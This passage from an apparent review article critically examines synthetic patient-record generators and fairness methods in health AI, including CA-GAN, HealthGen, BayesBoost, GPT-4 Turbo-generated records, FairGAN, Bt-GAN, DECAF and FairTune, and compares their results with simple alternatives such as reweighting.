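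A bigger weakness is that Marchesi and colleagues compared CA-GAN with SMOTE only for realism. They left SMOTE out of the lactate test, and they didn't try duplicating the real Black patients' records or giving them more weight. Any of these methods might have narrowed the gap as much as CA-GAN did.

### Removing 80% of the women's data

In another experiment, the team created an artificial shortage by removing 80% of the female patients' data from the sepsis dataset, then trained CA-GAN on what was left. They then trained a neural network to predict patients' measurements and tested it on women. The table gives the median error across 34 variables and the individual errors for three of them.

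| Training data | Median error | Heart rate | Sodium | Platelets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real, most women removed | 4.78 | 12.1 | 32.7 | 134 |
| Full real data | 3.29 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 44 |
| Synthetic only | 3.19 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 53 |
| Real and synthetic | 2.87 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 57 |

Synthetic records did about as well as the full real data, although the generator was trained on only a fifth of the women's data. Real and synthetic records combined did better than the full real data on 21 of the 34 variables.

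The median is a poor summary because the variables have different units and it depends only on the one or two in the middle. The sodium column is more informative. Blood sodium normally lies between about 135 and 145 millimoles per litre, so guessing 140 for everyone would usually be wrong by only a few units. The network trained on the reduced data had an average error of 32.7, which means it had hardly learned anything. The same happened in a version of the test with Black patients, where adding synthetic records cut the sodium error from 29.0 to 3.7. Such a network probably needs more training examples or more rounds of training, and copies of the real records might also have fixed the problem.

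### HealthGen

An earlier generator, HealthGen, also let users choose a patient's group. In *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (2022), Bing, Dittadi and colleagues trained it on intensive care stays from a MIMIC-III cohort of 34,472 patients. One hidden variable represents what stays fixed about a patient, and others represent what changes over time. HealthGen generates the pattern of missing measurements separately from the measurements, because what staff choose to measure is informative.

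The team first trained a predictor only on HealthGen's synthetic records to forecast five treatments from the first six hours of a stay, then tested it on real patients. The last column shows the best result from three other generators.

| Treatment | Real data | HealthGen | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.809 | 0.769 | 0.639 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
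| Colloid fluids | 0.751 | 0.664 | 0.661 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.562 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.553 |

HealthGen's records cost between 0.04 and 0.09 of AUROC, so they were clearly worse than real ones.

Generated patients could still be useful as an addition to real data. With real data alone, the predictor of colloid fluids had an AUROC below 0.5 for patients with government insurance, a small group in this dataset. Bing and colleagues generated extra patients until every insurance type had the same number. The AUROC for government-insured patients rose significantly, and no other group did worse. It also rose for patients who paid for themselves, another small group.

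The data contained very few government-insured patients who received colloid fluids, so the low original score was probably partly due to chance. The team also chose this example because the gap was large, and almost any change to the predictor would tend to raise such a low score. The rival generators received the same number of extra records but couldn't target them to a group, and the team didn't compare the method with simple oversampling.

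Augmentation didn't help in every case. Bing and colleagues concluded that it works only if the small group scores far enough below the other groups and those groups score reasonably well, so that there is something to learn from them.

### A separate generator for each group

CA-GAN and HealthGen train on data from all patients, whereas Perets and Rappoport (2023), in *Supopulation-Specific Synthetic EHR for Better Mortality Prediction*, trained a separate CTGAN and a separate predictor for each small ethnic group. They predicted deaths in two MIMIC cohorts, one with sepsis and one with heart failure.

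| Group | Cohort | Own real data | SMOTE | Own CTGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | sepsis | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.834 |
| Asian | sepsis | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.903 |
| Hispanic | sepsis | 0.556 | 0.642 | 0.695 |
| Black | heart failure | 0.739 | 0.682 | 0.774 |
| Asian | heart failure | 0.673 | 0.579 | 0.721 |
| Hispanic | heart failure | 0.622 | 0.556 | 0.732 |

The comparison favours CTGAN, which appears to do best in all six cases. Perets and Rappoport tried adding from zero to ten times as many synthetic records as real ones, and reported the result for the amount that gave the best test score. Since adding none was an option, the reported score could not fall below that of the same model without synthetic records. The groups are also very small. The sepsis cohort seems to include 143 Asian patients, of whom about 50 would be in the test set. If a fifth of them died, the increase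 from 0.751 to 0.903 is based on about ten deaths.

### BayesBoost

All these methods require someone to decide which group needs more records. BayesBoost, the Bayesian network that nearly doubled some minorities in Alattal and colleagues' comparison, searches for these groups automatically. Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data*. A simple classifier predicts a disease, and the program selects the patients whose predictions are uncertain, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian network, trained on the whole dataset, then generates new patients with the same characteristics. The user can enlarge the dataset by 50%, 100% or 200%.

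The team used two synthetic datasets that imitate British primary care records. One covers heart disease risk in 499,344 patients and the other covers Covid-19 in 779,546. Using synthetic data again makes the generator's task easier.

When the researchers deliberately distorted the ethnic mix of the heart data, BayesBoost detected which groups they had cut. On the undistorted data, it flagged South Asian and Black patients as groups to add to. But a prediction can be uncertain even when there is plenty of data. A patient whose true risk of a stroke is 50% should get a probability of 0.5, however many similar patients the dataset has. BayesBoost may therefore add patients from groups at higher risk as well as from groups with little data.

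These results are for predicting strokes and heart attacks, with ethnicity as the attribute of interest. Fair-SMOTE is a variant of SMOTE that balances groups as well as classes.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| BayesBoost, 50% more records | 0.826 | 0.746 |
| BayesBoost, 200% more records | 0.830 | 0.730 |
| SMOTE | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.65 | 0.63 |

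AUROC barely changed, which suggests that the predictor mainly flagged fewer people. That raises accuracy when a disease is rare, though Draghi and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an improvement. In another experiment, they selected the uncertain patients with a fairness measure instead. Enlarging the dataset by 200% then raised the share of strokes and heart attacks detected from 30% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.731. BayesBoost seems mainly to have changed how readily the predictor flags patients, which a hospital can do by moving the threshold. The main results don't include scores for each ethnic group, so they can't show whether predictions improved for any group.

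### Patients written by GPT-4 Turbo

A general language model can also write records for a chosen group if its prompt includes a few real examples. In their review of such models, Smolyak and colleagues called for comparing them with the usual ways of helping small groups. *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison.

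The researchers used MIMIC-IV and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Each training set had 1,000 White patients and 100 from one other group: Black, Asian or Hispanic. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the dataset, 20 real patients from the smaller group and a request such as "generate data for 10 Asian patients". They then added the generated patients to the training data and fitted a logistic regression. They compared this method with weighting the smaller group more heavily, fitting separate models and using SMOTE, and repeated everything 25 times with different training patients.

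GPT-4 Turbo's records outperformed those from the standard methods in most experiments, but a standard method sometimes did as well or better. Naming the group in the prompt brought little or no improvement.

The synthetic Black patients that GPT-4 Turbo generated for MIMIC-IV were no closer to real Black patients than to real White ones. The synthetic Hispanic participants in Framingham were closer to real Hispanic participants, but a classifier trained to tell the groups apart still placed them between the two. Blood pressures in the synthetic MIMIC-IV records clustered too tightly around the average, and in the synthetic Framingham records they did not tend to rise with age. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding plausible patients of any group, which makes a regression fitted to little data more stable. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may imitate a group more closely.

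The 20 examples could also have given GPT-4 Turbo an advantage, because the team drew them from the original dataset. Any that weren't among the 100 training patients would have supplied information the other methods didn't have.

### Balancing every group and class

None of these experiments shows in general when adding patients should help. Ma and colleagues, whose analysis of the equal opportunity gap covers two groups and two classes, prove a result for what they call full balancing, which enlarges every cell to the size of the largest. In the example where the condition occurs in 20% of 7,100 White patients and 10% of 800 Black patients, that means:

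| Cell | Real patients | Synthetic patients to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, with the condition | 1,420 | 4,260 |
| White, without it | 5,680 | 0 |
| Black, with the condition | 80 | 5,600 |
| Black, without it | 720 | 4,960 |

There would be 70 synthetic Black cases for every real one.

The theorem gives a minimum for how much the gap shrinks:

$$K\Big[\log\big(1+(\text{OR}-1)(\bar\omega_B+\kappa)\big)+c'\big(\alpha_1-\tfrac12\big)+\log\tfrac{1}{\rho_A}\Big]-C\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

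The first term in the large brackets is the benefit of making the condition equally common in both groups. OR is the odds ratio (2.25 here), $\bar\omega_B$ is the Black share of all cases (0.053), and $\kappa$ measures how much larger that share is among cases just below the decision boundary. The second term is the benefit of equal group sizes, where $\alpha_1$ is the White share once the prevalences are equal (0.89) and $c'$ is the strength of the effect of group size near the boundary. The third term is the benefit of having as many cases as non-cases, where $\rho_A$ is the odds of the condition in White patients (0.25). The constant $K$ depends mainly on $\kappa$ and on how many cases lie near the boundary. The generator's error, weighted towards the cells with the most synthetic records, is $\epsilon$, and $C$ measures how sensitive the balanced predictor is to that error.

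If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the first term is 0.28 and the third is 1.39, five times as large. But the third term has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to 20%, so much of the guaranteed improvement may be available without generating synthetic patients.

The theorem also has limits that matter in medicine. It assumes the condition is rarer in the smaller group, which wasn't true of the cancer recurrences Khor and colleagues studied. Full balancing gives nearly the best possible accuracy in an imaginary population where all four cells are equally common, but a predictor trained on the original data may be more accurate in the real population. Balancing can also leave some of the gap. If a disease produces clear symptoms in 80% of White cases and 60% of Black cases, adding more cases doesn't make the symptoms clearer.

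Ma and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data and a perfect generator, full balancing is equivalent to giving each cell more weight.

### Choosing how many patients to add

Because equal-sized cells aren't always best, Ma and colleagues also propose a search procedure called ACASA. It starts with no synthetic records and tries changing the number in one cell at a time. For each option, it trains generators and a predictor on part of the real data, then measures the equal opportunity gap and the accuracy on the rest. It rejects any option that lowers accuracy too much, for example by more than one percentage point, and chooses the remaining option that narrows the gap most. It can also remove synthetic records it added earlier. When no single change helps enough, it searches more widely around the current solution before stopping.

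The simulation used to test ACASA had 2,000 cases and 3,000 non-cases in one group, and 1,000 cases and 3,000 non-cases in the other. Results are averages over 200 runs, on test data with the same number of people in each combination of group and case status.

| Method | Gap (points) | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 28.0 | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Full balancing by weights | 23.6 | 73.5% | 0.792 |
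| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| ACASA with weights | 16.7 | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3% | 0.821 |

Choosing the amounts well narrowed the gap more than replacing weights with SMOTE's new records did.

On the real reoffending data, full balancing narrowed the gap between men and women, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. This held for weights, SMOTE and a diffusion model over 100 random splits. When accuracy was the constraint, the diffusion model ended with about the same gap as SMOTE. The diffusion model did best when the constraint was the Matthews correlation coefficient, a performance measure that also accounts for class imbalance.

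ACASA has not yet been shown to work on patients, and it would be hard to use with small groups. In the simulation, it accepted a change if the gap narrowed by more than 0.3 percentage points. With only 80 Black cases to check against, a single patient changes the detection rate by 1.25 points, so a few individuals could determine which changes the search accepts.

### Objections to synthetic patients

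Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argues that synthetic patients are a false promise for groups that medicine serves badly, partly because a generator can't learn what a group's few records don't show. If 2% of Black patients with a condition develop a particular complication, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 Black cases in the running example has it. In that case, the generator must leave the complication out or copy its frequency from White patients. Baggio compares this to weather models that were trained only on weak tropical cyclones and failed to predict strong ones. Bing and colleagues acknowledge that their own model can't produce patients too unlike those in its training data.

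A generator can learn a good deal about a small group from other groups' data, as CA-GAN does, but only data from real patients in the small group can show which relationships the groups share.

Baggio also argues that neural generators are too opaque for anyone to tell whether they have amplified a bias. That seems too strong, because researchers can compare a network's output with real patients, group by group, without understanding the network, as several audits have done. Baggio answers a version of this objection by saying that the uncertainty is itself an ethical problem when a hidden bias could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The argument is strongest for groups with too few real patients for a reliable comparison, and weaker for Bayesian networks such as BayesBoost, whose tables anyone can inspect.

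Synthetic patients may also weaken the case for recruiting real ones. In Baggio's example, people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of a dataset but 15% of the population. A generator could add enough synthetic patients to match the population share, and funders might conclude that the problem was solved. Marchesi and colleagues also warn against discouraging underrepresented groups from taking part. Supporters can argue that these groups are hard to reach and that synthetic data are better than nothing, but Baggio thinks a false impression of inclusion may be worse than an acknowledged gap. None of these studies measured whether synthetic data reduce recruitment. Publishing the numbers of real and synthetic patients in each group would at least keep the shortage visible.

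Consent is a further difficulty, because people who agree to share their records may not expect a program to use those records to represent people they hardly resemble. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) worked with data from a pregnancy and early parenthood programme that Aboriginal women and Elders in Western Australia helped to design. The mothers had consented to research use. The team insists that synthetic data must not replace consent or community control, or be used to get around restrictions on sensitive data.

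Their study also shows how hard it is to check results for a very small group. It predicted psychological distress among 288 Aboriginal mothers. Adding synthetic mothers from TVAE, the autoencoder for tables, raised the best model's F1 from 0.752 to 0.817. F1 improved at every amount of synthetic data they tried, so the gain probably wasn't due to a lucky choice among the 120 combinations of generator, amount and predictor. But AUROC hardly changed (0.933 to 0.934), which suggests that the synthetic data changed where the model separated high from low risk without improving how it ranked the mothers.

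Wang and colleagues' sample was too small to test whether the model worked equally well for mothers of different ages, language groups or communities. They also couldn't test it on a site left out of training, because the data lacked labels for the six sites. Small numbers limited other studies too. Bing and colleagues had no Asian patients who received colloid fluids in their validation data, so they couldn't calculate an AUROC for that group. Smolyak and colleagues left out heart failure among Asian participants in Framingham, where only 3 of 111 had it.

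Synthetic patients can't replace real ones in a test set, because testing a predictor on them only measures how well it agrees with the generator. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 real cases. If 5% of a group has the condition, finding that many means testing about 1,200 people from the group. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) recommends recruiting dedicated validation cohorts for underrepresented groups, and warns that collecting more data indiscriminately mostly adds people from groups that are already well represented.

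## Training models to satisfy a fairness rule

Adding synthetic patients changes the number of records from each group in a predictor's training data. Another family of methods changes the generator's training goal, so that it learns an altered version of the real distribution in which a chosen link, such as that between race and outcome, is weaker or absent.

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) explain in *FairGAN* why the easiest approach, assigning group labels at random, fails. If a hospital copied its records and filled in the race column at random, the copy would have no link between race and outcome. But other columns, such as insurance type, would still differ between the actual groups. A predictor trained on the copy would learn from those columns and treat real Black and White patients differently.

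Most of these methods aim for demographic parity, which means that the predictor flags the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid \text{Black})=\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid \text{White}).$$

The parity gap is the difference between the shares of patients flagged in the two groups. Unlike the equal opportunity gap, it doesn't depend on who is ill. If a condition occurs in 20% of 7,100 White patients and 10% of 800 Black patients, a perfect predictor has a parity gap of 10 percentage points. Closing the gap would mean flagging 80 healthy Black patients or missing 710 White cases. Parity makes more sense when the recorded difference is an error, as it was for the algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness.

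### A penalty for differences between groups

The simplest device adds a second term to the loss that training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{fair}}.$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the real data, the second measures the difference between groups, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a generator's only outputs are the rates of the condition in each group. Its data loss is the squared error averaged over all patients, its fairness loss is the squared difference between the two rates, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The combined loss is lowest when the rates are 19.5% for White patients and 14.7% for Black patients. This halves the gap, and almost all of the change is in the Black patients' records, because an error in their rate affects fewer people and so adds less to the data loss.

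In *Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks*, Bin Tarek, Poulain and Beheshti (2024) added a penalty of this kind to the next-event generator HALO. They mixed its output with real records and predicted whether patients would die at their next visit. The table gives their MIMIC-III results for 5,000 real and 2,500 synthetic records. A flagging ratio of 1 means parity between ethnic groups.

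| Training data | Flagging ratio | Deaths detected in the worst-served group | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 0.99 | 67% | 0.55 |
| With duplicated minority patients | 0.99 | 14% | 0.28 |
| With ordinary HALO records | 0.98 | 14% | 0.27 |
| With penalised HALO records | 1.10 | 78% | 0.46 |

The penalised records improved detection in the worst-served group, but the lower F1 suggests that part of this gain came from more false alarms. Models trained on real data alone already flagged the groups at almost equal rates. Duplicating some patients cut detection from 67% to 14%, an odd result that makes that comparison hard to trust.

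Bin Tarek and colleagues count their method as the best in 13 of 24 comparisons across MIMIC-III and a children's dataset. If the best flagging ratio is the one closest to 1, their table shows only seven clear wins and one tie. On the children's data, F1 with the penalised records was 0.10 or less.

A stronger penalty can also satisfy the rule but make the model too poor at detection to be useful. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.2 to 1.5 brought the flagging ratio on MIMIC-III to 0.99, but detection in the worst-served group fell from 78% to 15%.

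### An adversary that guesses the group

FairGAN adds a second discriminator to a GAN. The first, $D_1$, compares synthetic records with real ones as usual. The second, $D_2$, looks only at synthetic records and tries to guess each patient's group $s$. The networks play the game

$$\min_G\max_{D_1,D_2}\;V_1(G,D_1)+\lambda V_2(G,D_2),$$

$$V_2=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_2(\hat x,\hat y)\mid s=1\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D_2(\hat x,\hat y))\mid s=0\big].$$

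Here $\hat x$ is the rest of the synthetic record and $\hat y$ is the outcome. $V_2$ is 0 when $D_2$ always guesses the group correctly and about −1.39 when it can do no better than chance, so minimizing $V_2$ trains the generator to hide the group.

This rule covers every column, not only the outcome. If the groups are men and women, training rewards the generator for giving both the same heights, the same blood counts and the same number of pregnancies. *Fairness GAN* (2018) comes closer to what medicine needs because it can apply the fairness loss only to synthetic people with a positive outcome, which corresponds to equal opportunity.

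*Bt-GAN* (Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues, 2024) is a GAN for health records that replaces the guessing game with an estimate of mutual information. It adds the penalty $\alpha I(W;S)$, where $W$ is the synthetic record and $S$ the group. The penalty is zero when the record contains no information about the group. The GAN also uses log disparity to find groups that it under-represented in a first round, then trains on them more often.

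The team trained predictors on synthetic copies of MIMIC-III and compared results for Black and White patients. The figures are for predicting death in hospital with a simple regression.

| Training data | AUROC gap | Parity gap (points) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.043 | 4.6 | 0.396 |
| HealthGAN | 0.082 | 15.4 | 0.370 |
| FairGAN | 0.021 | 0.4 | 0.328 |
| Bt-GAN | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.399 |

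HealthGAN, which has no fairness rule, produced data with a parity gap more than three times as large as the gap in the real data. Bt-GAN removed the gap without lowering F1, which is the most encouraging result for any of these generators on health records. However, the team chose $\alpha=0.5$ after looking at accuracy on both the training and test data, which can inflate the scores. At $\alpha=1$, accuracy dropped severely. The team didn't compare Bt-GAN with simple reweighting.

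### Removing arrows from a causal graph

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, take a more selective approach. They start with a graph whose arrows show which attributes cause which, and give each attribute its own small generating network that sees only the attribute's direct causes. To remove the arrow from race to outcome, the program generates the outcome as if the patient's race had been drawn at random. The synthetic patient's own race stays in the record. This happens after training, so one model can produce datasets that follow different rules.

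Van Breugel and colleagues tested three rules on census data, with sex as the protected attribute and high income as the outcome.

| Rule | Links it removes | AUROC | Parity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 0.781 | 19.8 |
| Unawareness | the direct effect of sex on income | 0.765 | 5.4 |
| Conditional fairness | all links except those through approved attributes | 0.769 | 3.9 |
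| Demographic parity | all links | 0.672 | 0.1 |

DECAF can't enforce equal opportunity, because that depends on the mistakes a particular predictor makes as well as on the data.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied the three rules to ten generators, using the census data and records of reoffending. The rules reduced the parity gap in all four families of generator, but made the synthetic records much less useful. For TabPFN, the generator whose records were most useful, enforcing demographic parity on the census data cut the gap from 20.0 to 5.6 points, but also cut the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.489, which is no better than guessing.

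A predictor that guesses at random treats groups alike, so a fairness rule can narrow the gap between groups simply by making predictions worse. To measure this effect, Golob and colleagues randomly scrambled the outcomes until the predictor lost as much AUROC as it had under each rule. Across 11 datasets, scrambling narrowed TabPFN's gap 98% as much as demographic parity did and 82% as much as conditional fairness did. Most of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore have come from worse predictions.

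### FairTabGen

A user can prompt a language model to follow a fairness rule. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o with 200 example records from a MIMIC-IV dataset of 418,640. They described the dataset, named race as the sensitive attribute and length of stay as the outcome, and asked for new records that were varied and causally fair. The system scores each batch for fairness and usefulness and revises the prompt if the batch falls short. It produced 3,400 synthetic MIMIC-IV records.

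One of its measures of counterfactual fairness asks whether a prediction changes when only the patient's race does. Van Breugel and colleagues write this kind of measure as

$$\big|P_{A=0}(\hat Y\mid X)-P_{A=1}(\hat Y\mid X)\big|,$$

where $A$ is the sensitive attribute, $X$ the rest of the record and $\hat Y$ the prediction. A predictor that never receives race as an input scores a perfect zero, even if it relies heavily on insurance type or postcode.

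The majority race fell from 81.8% of the real records to 52.4% of the synthetic ones. Nagesh and colleagues count this as an improvement in fairness, but changing the size of a group does not weaken the link between race and outcome. If the 200 examples were a random sample, only about 36 came from other races, and GPT-4o generated about 1,600 synthetic patients from them. The team then trained predictors on the real and synthetic records combined. If they used all the real records, the majority's share of the combined data would have fallen only from 81.8% to 81.6%.

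The fairness results for MIMIC-IV are also weak. The total difference in predictions between races went from 1.5 percentage points with real data to 0.7 with FairTabGen, but the standard deviation across five runs was 6.1 points. The part of the difference that passes through age and sex fell more clearly, from 3.6 points to 1.0.

Nagesh and colleagues report that FairTabGen had better recall and AUROC than DECAF and CLLM, another generator based on a language model. This is doubtful evidence that its synthetic medical records are useful, because the MIMIC-IV predictors were also trained on real records. Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) report in *FairCauseSyn* that a related method reduced bias in health data by 70%. They used predictors designed to be causally fair, so the synthetic records may account for only part of the reduction.

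### FairTune

Fairness rules can also apply to the predictor. In their FairTune experiments, Panchumarthi and colleagues adapted a pretrained pulse model to estimate heart rate. They compared four model sizes, from 19 million to one billion parameters, and tried three remedies on the smallest, including the weighting described earlier.

The second, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever sex has the larger error. If $L_g$ is the error for group $g$, its weight is

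$$w_g=1+\eta\,\frac{L_g-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}.$$

With only two groups, the fraction is always 0 for one and 1 for the other, so the sex with the larger error gets the same extra weight, $\eta$, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10 beats per minute.

The third remedy is an adversary that tries to guess the patient's sex from the model's internal summary of the signal. The model should minimise its heart rate error minus $\lambda H$, where $H$ is the uncertainty of the guess. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward confident guesses and is presumably a mistake.)

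The table gives the gap between the average errors for men and women, in beats per minute. The last three columns are for the smallest model.

| Trained on → tested on | Smallest model | Largest model | Weighting | GroupDRO | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wristband → smartphone | 2.36 | 2.64 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Wristband → hospital | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Smartphone → wristband | 6.99 | 6.71 | 6.86 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
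| Smartphone → hospital | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| Hospital → smartphone | 4.93 | 2.65 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
| Hospital → wristband | 6.75 | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 8.01 |

In Panchumarthi and colleagues' results, the largest model had a wider gap than the smallest in three of the six transfers and a narrower gap in the other three, although they conclude that larger models consistently made the disparity worse. GroupDRO and the adversary each widened the gap in four transfers, and weighting widened it in three.

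GroupDRO reduced the gap most when the model moved from hospital to smartphone data, from 4.93 to 2.03, but the average error nearly doubled, from 18.7 to 37.0 beats per minute. When the model moved from wristband to smartphone data, all three remedies reduced both the gap and the average error. However, the 95% confidence interval for the original gap in that case runs from −0.23 to 4.95, so there may have been little to correct.

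The adversary hardly changed the model. A standard measure of how much its internal summaries differ between men and women fell by 0.5% with the adversary and by 13% with simple weighting.

All these models estimated heart rate poorly on devices they weren't trained on. In the two transfers to hospital data, the average error was about 25 beats per minute before any remedy. If heart rates there followed a bell curve with the reported spread, predicting the median for everyone would give an average error of about 18. Differences in performance between the sexes may not be the same in a model accurate enough to use.

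### When the difference is real

Men's and women's ECGs differ, and some of the differences matter for care. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, trained a network to identify sex from ECGs at an American hospital. The network had an AUROC of 0.947 on other patients there and 0.916 on patients in China. The team then ranked the network's outputs to place each ECG on a scale from 0 (most typically female) to 1 (most typically male). Women's scores tended to rise with age, while men's tended to fall.

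Models that used age, race and recorded sex to predict death within a year had an AUROC of 0.67. Replacing recorded sex with the ECG scale raised it to 0.72. The AUROC improved with the best of several machine learning methods but not with plain logistic regression. Death rates were higher near the middle of the scale than at its ends.

An adversary that removed every trace of sex from an ECG would also remove this information. Karabayir and colleagues didn't test such an adversary, so the size of the harm is unknown. The scale may also partly measure illness rather than sex, which strengthens the objection because the same features of the signal can reveal both sex and illness.

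A generator could do similar harm. The QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically, differs between men and women. Suppose the upper limit of normal is 450 milliseconds for men and 460 for women. If a generator gave both sexes the same distribution, a predictor might learn a single limit of 455. It would miss men with intervals of 450 to 455 and give false alarms for women at 455 to 460.

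Age raises the same problem because older patients are more likely to die in hospital. A predictor whose output cannot reflect this difference will underestimate the risk for older patients or overestimate it for younger ones. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues warn that forcing equality across ages could lead to unnecessary treatment, and they recommend consulting healthcare experts before choosing which attributes to protect.

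### Who draws the graph?

Conditional fairness partly addresses the objection because it can keep some paths and remove others. Suppose women's and men's hearts differ in ways that affect both the ECG and the risk of disease, and doctors also order fewer heart scans for women than for men with the same symptoms. A generator such as DECAF could keep the legitimate path from sex to diagnosis, which runs through the heart, and remove the illegitimate one, which runs through the doctor's decision to order a scan.

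Someone has to decide which arrows the causal graph contains and which paths are acceptable. Golob and colleagues drew their graphs by hand from knowledge of the subject. They tried three lists of protected and acceptable attributes for each dataset, because a short list of acceptable attributes makes conditional fairness behave more like demographic parity. Van Breugel and colleagues used graphs that algorithms had inferred from data. These algorithms look for attributes that are statistically independent, which often leaves the direction of an arrow undecided. For example, "insurance affects treatment, which affects survival" implies the same pattern of independence as the reverse order.

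The choice of graph may explain why the two teams disagree about unawareness. Removing the direct effect reduced the census gap from 19.8 to 5.4 points in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments, but only from 16.4 to 14.4 for the causal GANs that Golob and colleagues tested. The teams also protected different sets of attributes.

Causal graphs are harder to draw for health data. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues left DECAF out of their comparison because MIMIC-III had no established causal graph. FairTabGen's prompt lists age and sex as steps on the path from race to length of stay, although a person's race doesn't cause their age or sex. An ECG has no obvious causal graph, because its thousands of voltages aren't separate causes and effects.

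Even a correct causal graph can't separate effects that the records combine. If a dataset includes diagnoses but doesn't show which patients doctors chose not to scan, women with the disease who were never scanned appear healthy. The arrow from sex to diagnosis then combines biology with missed testing, and a generator can only keep or remove both. Separating them would take better data, such as a study that scanned everyone.

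### Comparison with reweighting

Reweighting can remove the link between group and outcome without a generator. Each patient in group $s$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

In the example with rates of 20% and 10%, the weights for Black patients are 1.90 with the condition and 0.90 without it, and the weights for White patients are 0.95 with it and 1.01 without it. The weighted rate is then 19% in both groups. All the records are still real, but the other columns are still associated with race, so a predictor can still flag the groups at different rates.

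*Where to Intervene?* (2026) provides a benchmark for fairness methods on private synthetic data. Golob and colleagues used it to compare reweighting with their own rules built into the generator MST. The table gives parity gaps in percentage points at two levels of privacy. The last row is for a method that adjusts the finished predictions separately for each group.

| Method | Census, $\epsilon=1$ | Census, $\epsilon=10$ | Reoffending, $\epsilon=1$ | Reoffending, $\epsilon=10$ |
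| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Reweighting | 8.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Conditional fairness | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Demographic parity | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 14.8 |
| Adjusted predictions | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On these two non-medical datasets, reweighting widened the gap in three of the four cases, and both causal rules did better than reweighting in those three. But every method was at most about a percentage point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, so the small gaps may again come from predictors that had learned little.

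The medical evidence doesn't favour the complicated methods as clearly. In FairTune, weighting did at least as well as the adversary overall. In *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe two clinical studies that duplicated records from women or minority groups, which has much the same effect as weighting, and call the improvements limited. Simple methods may achieve little, but a hospital can test them quickly and should do so before training a special generator.

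Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, found that methods for reducing bias performed differently on HealthGAN's synthetic copies of two health datasets than on the originals. A method that works on synthetic data may therefore fail in the clinic, so tests of these methods have to include data from real patients.

Golob and colleagues see one advantage in building the fairness rule into the generator because its effect stays with the data, whereas anyone who downloads an ordinary dataset can skip the reweighting. This can be a drawback in health research, because someone who used the altered records to study why a disease kills more Black patients might find no difference to explain. A hospital that releases such records should state which links it removed and give researchers who study disparities a way to use unaltered data.
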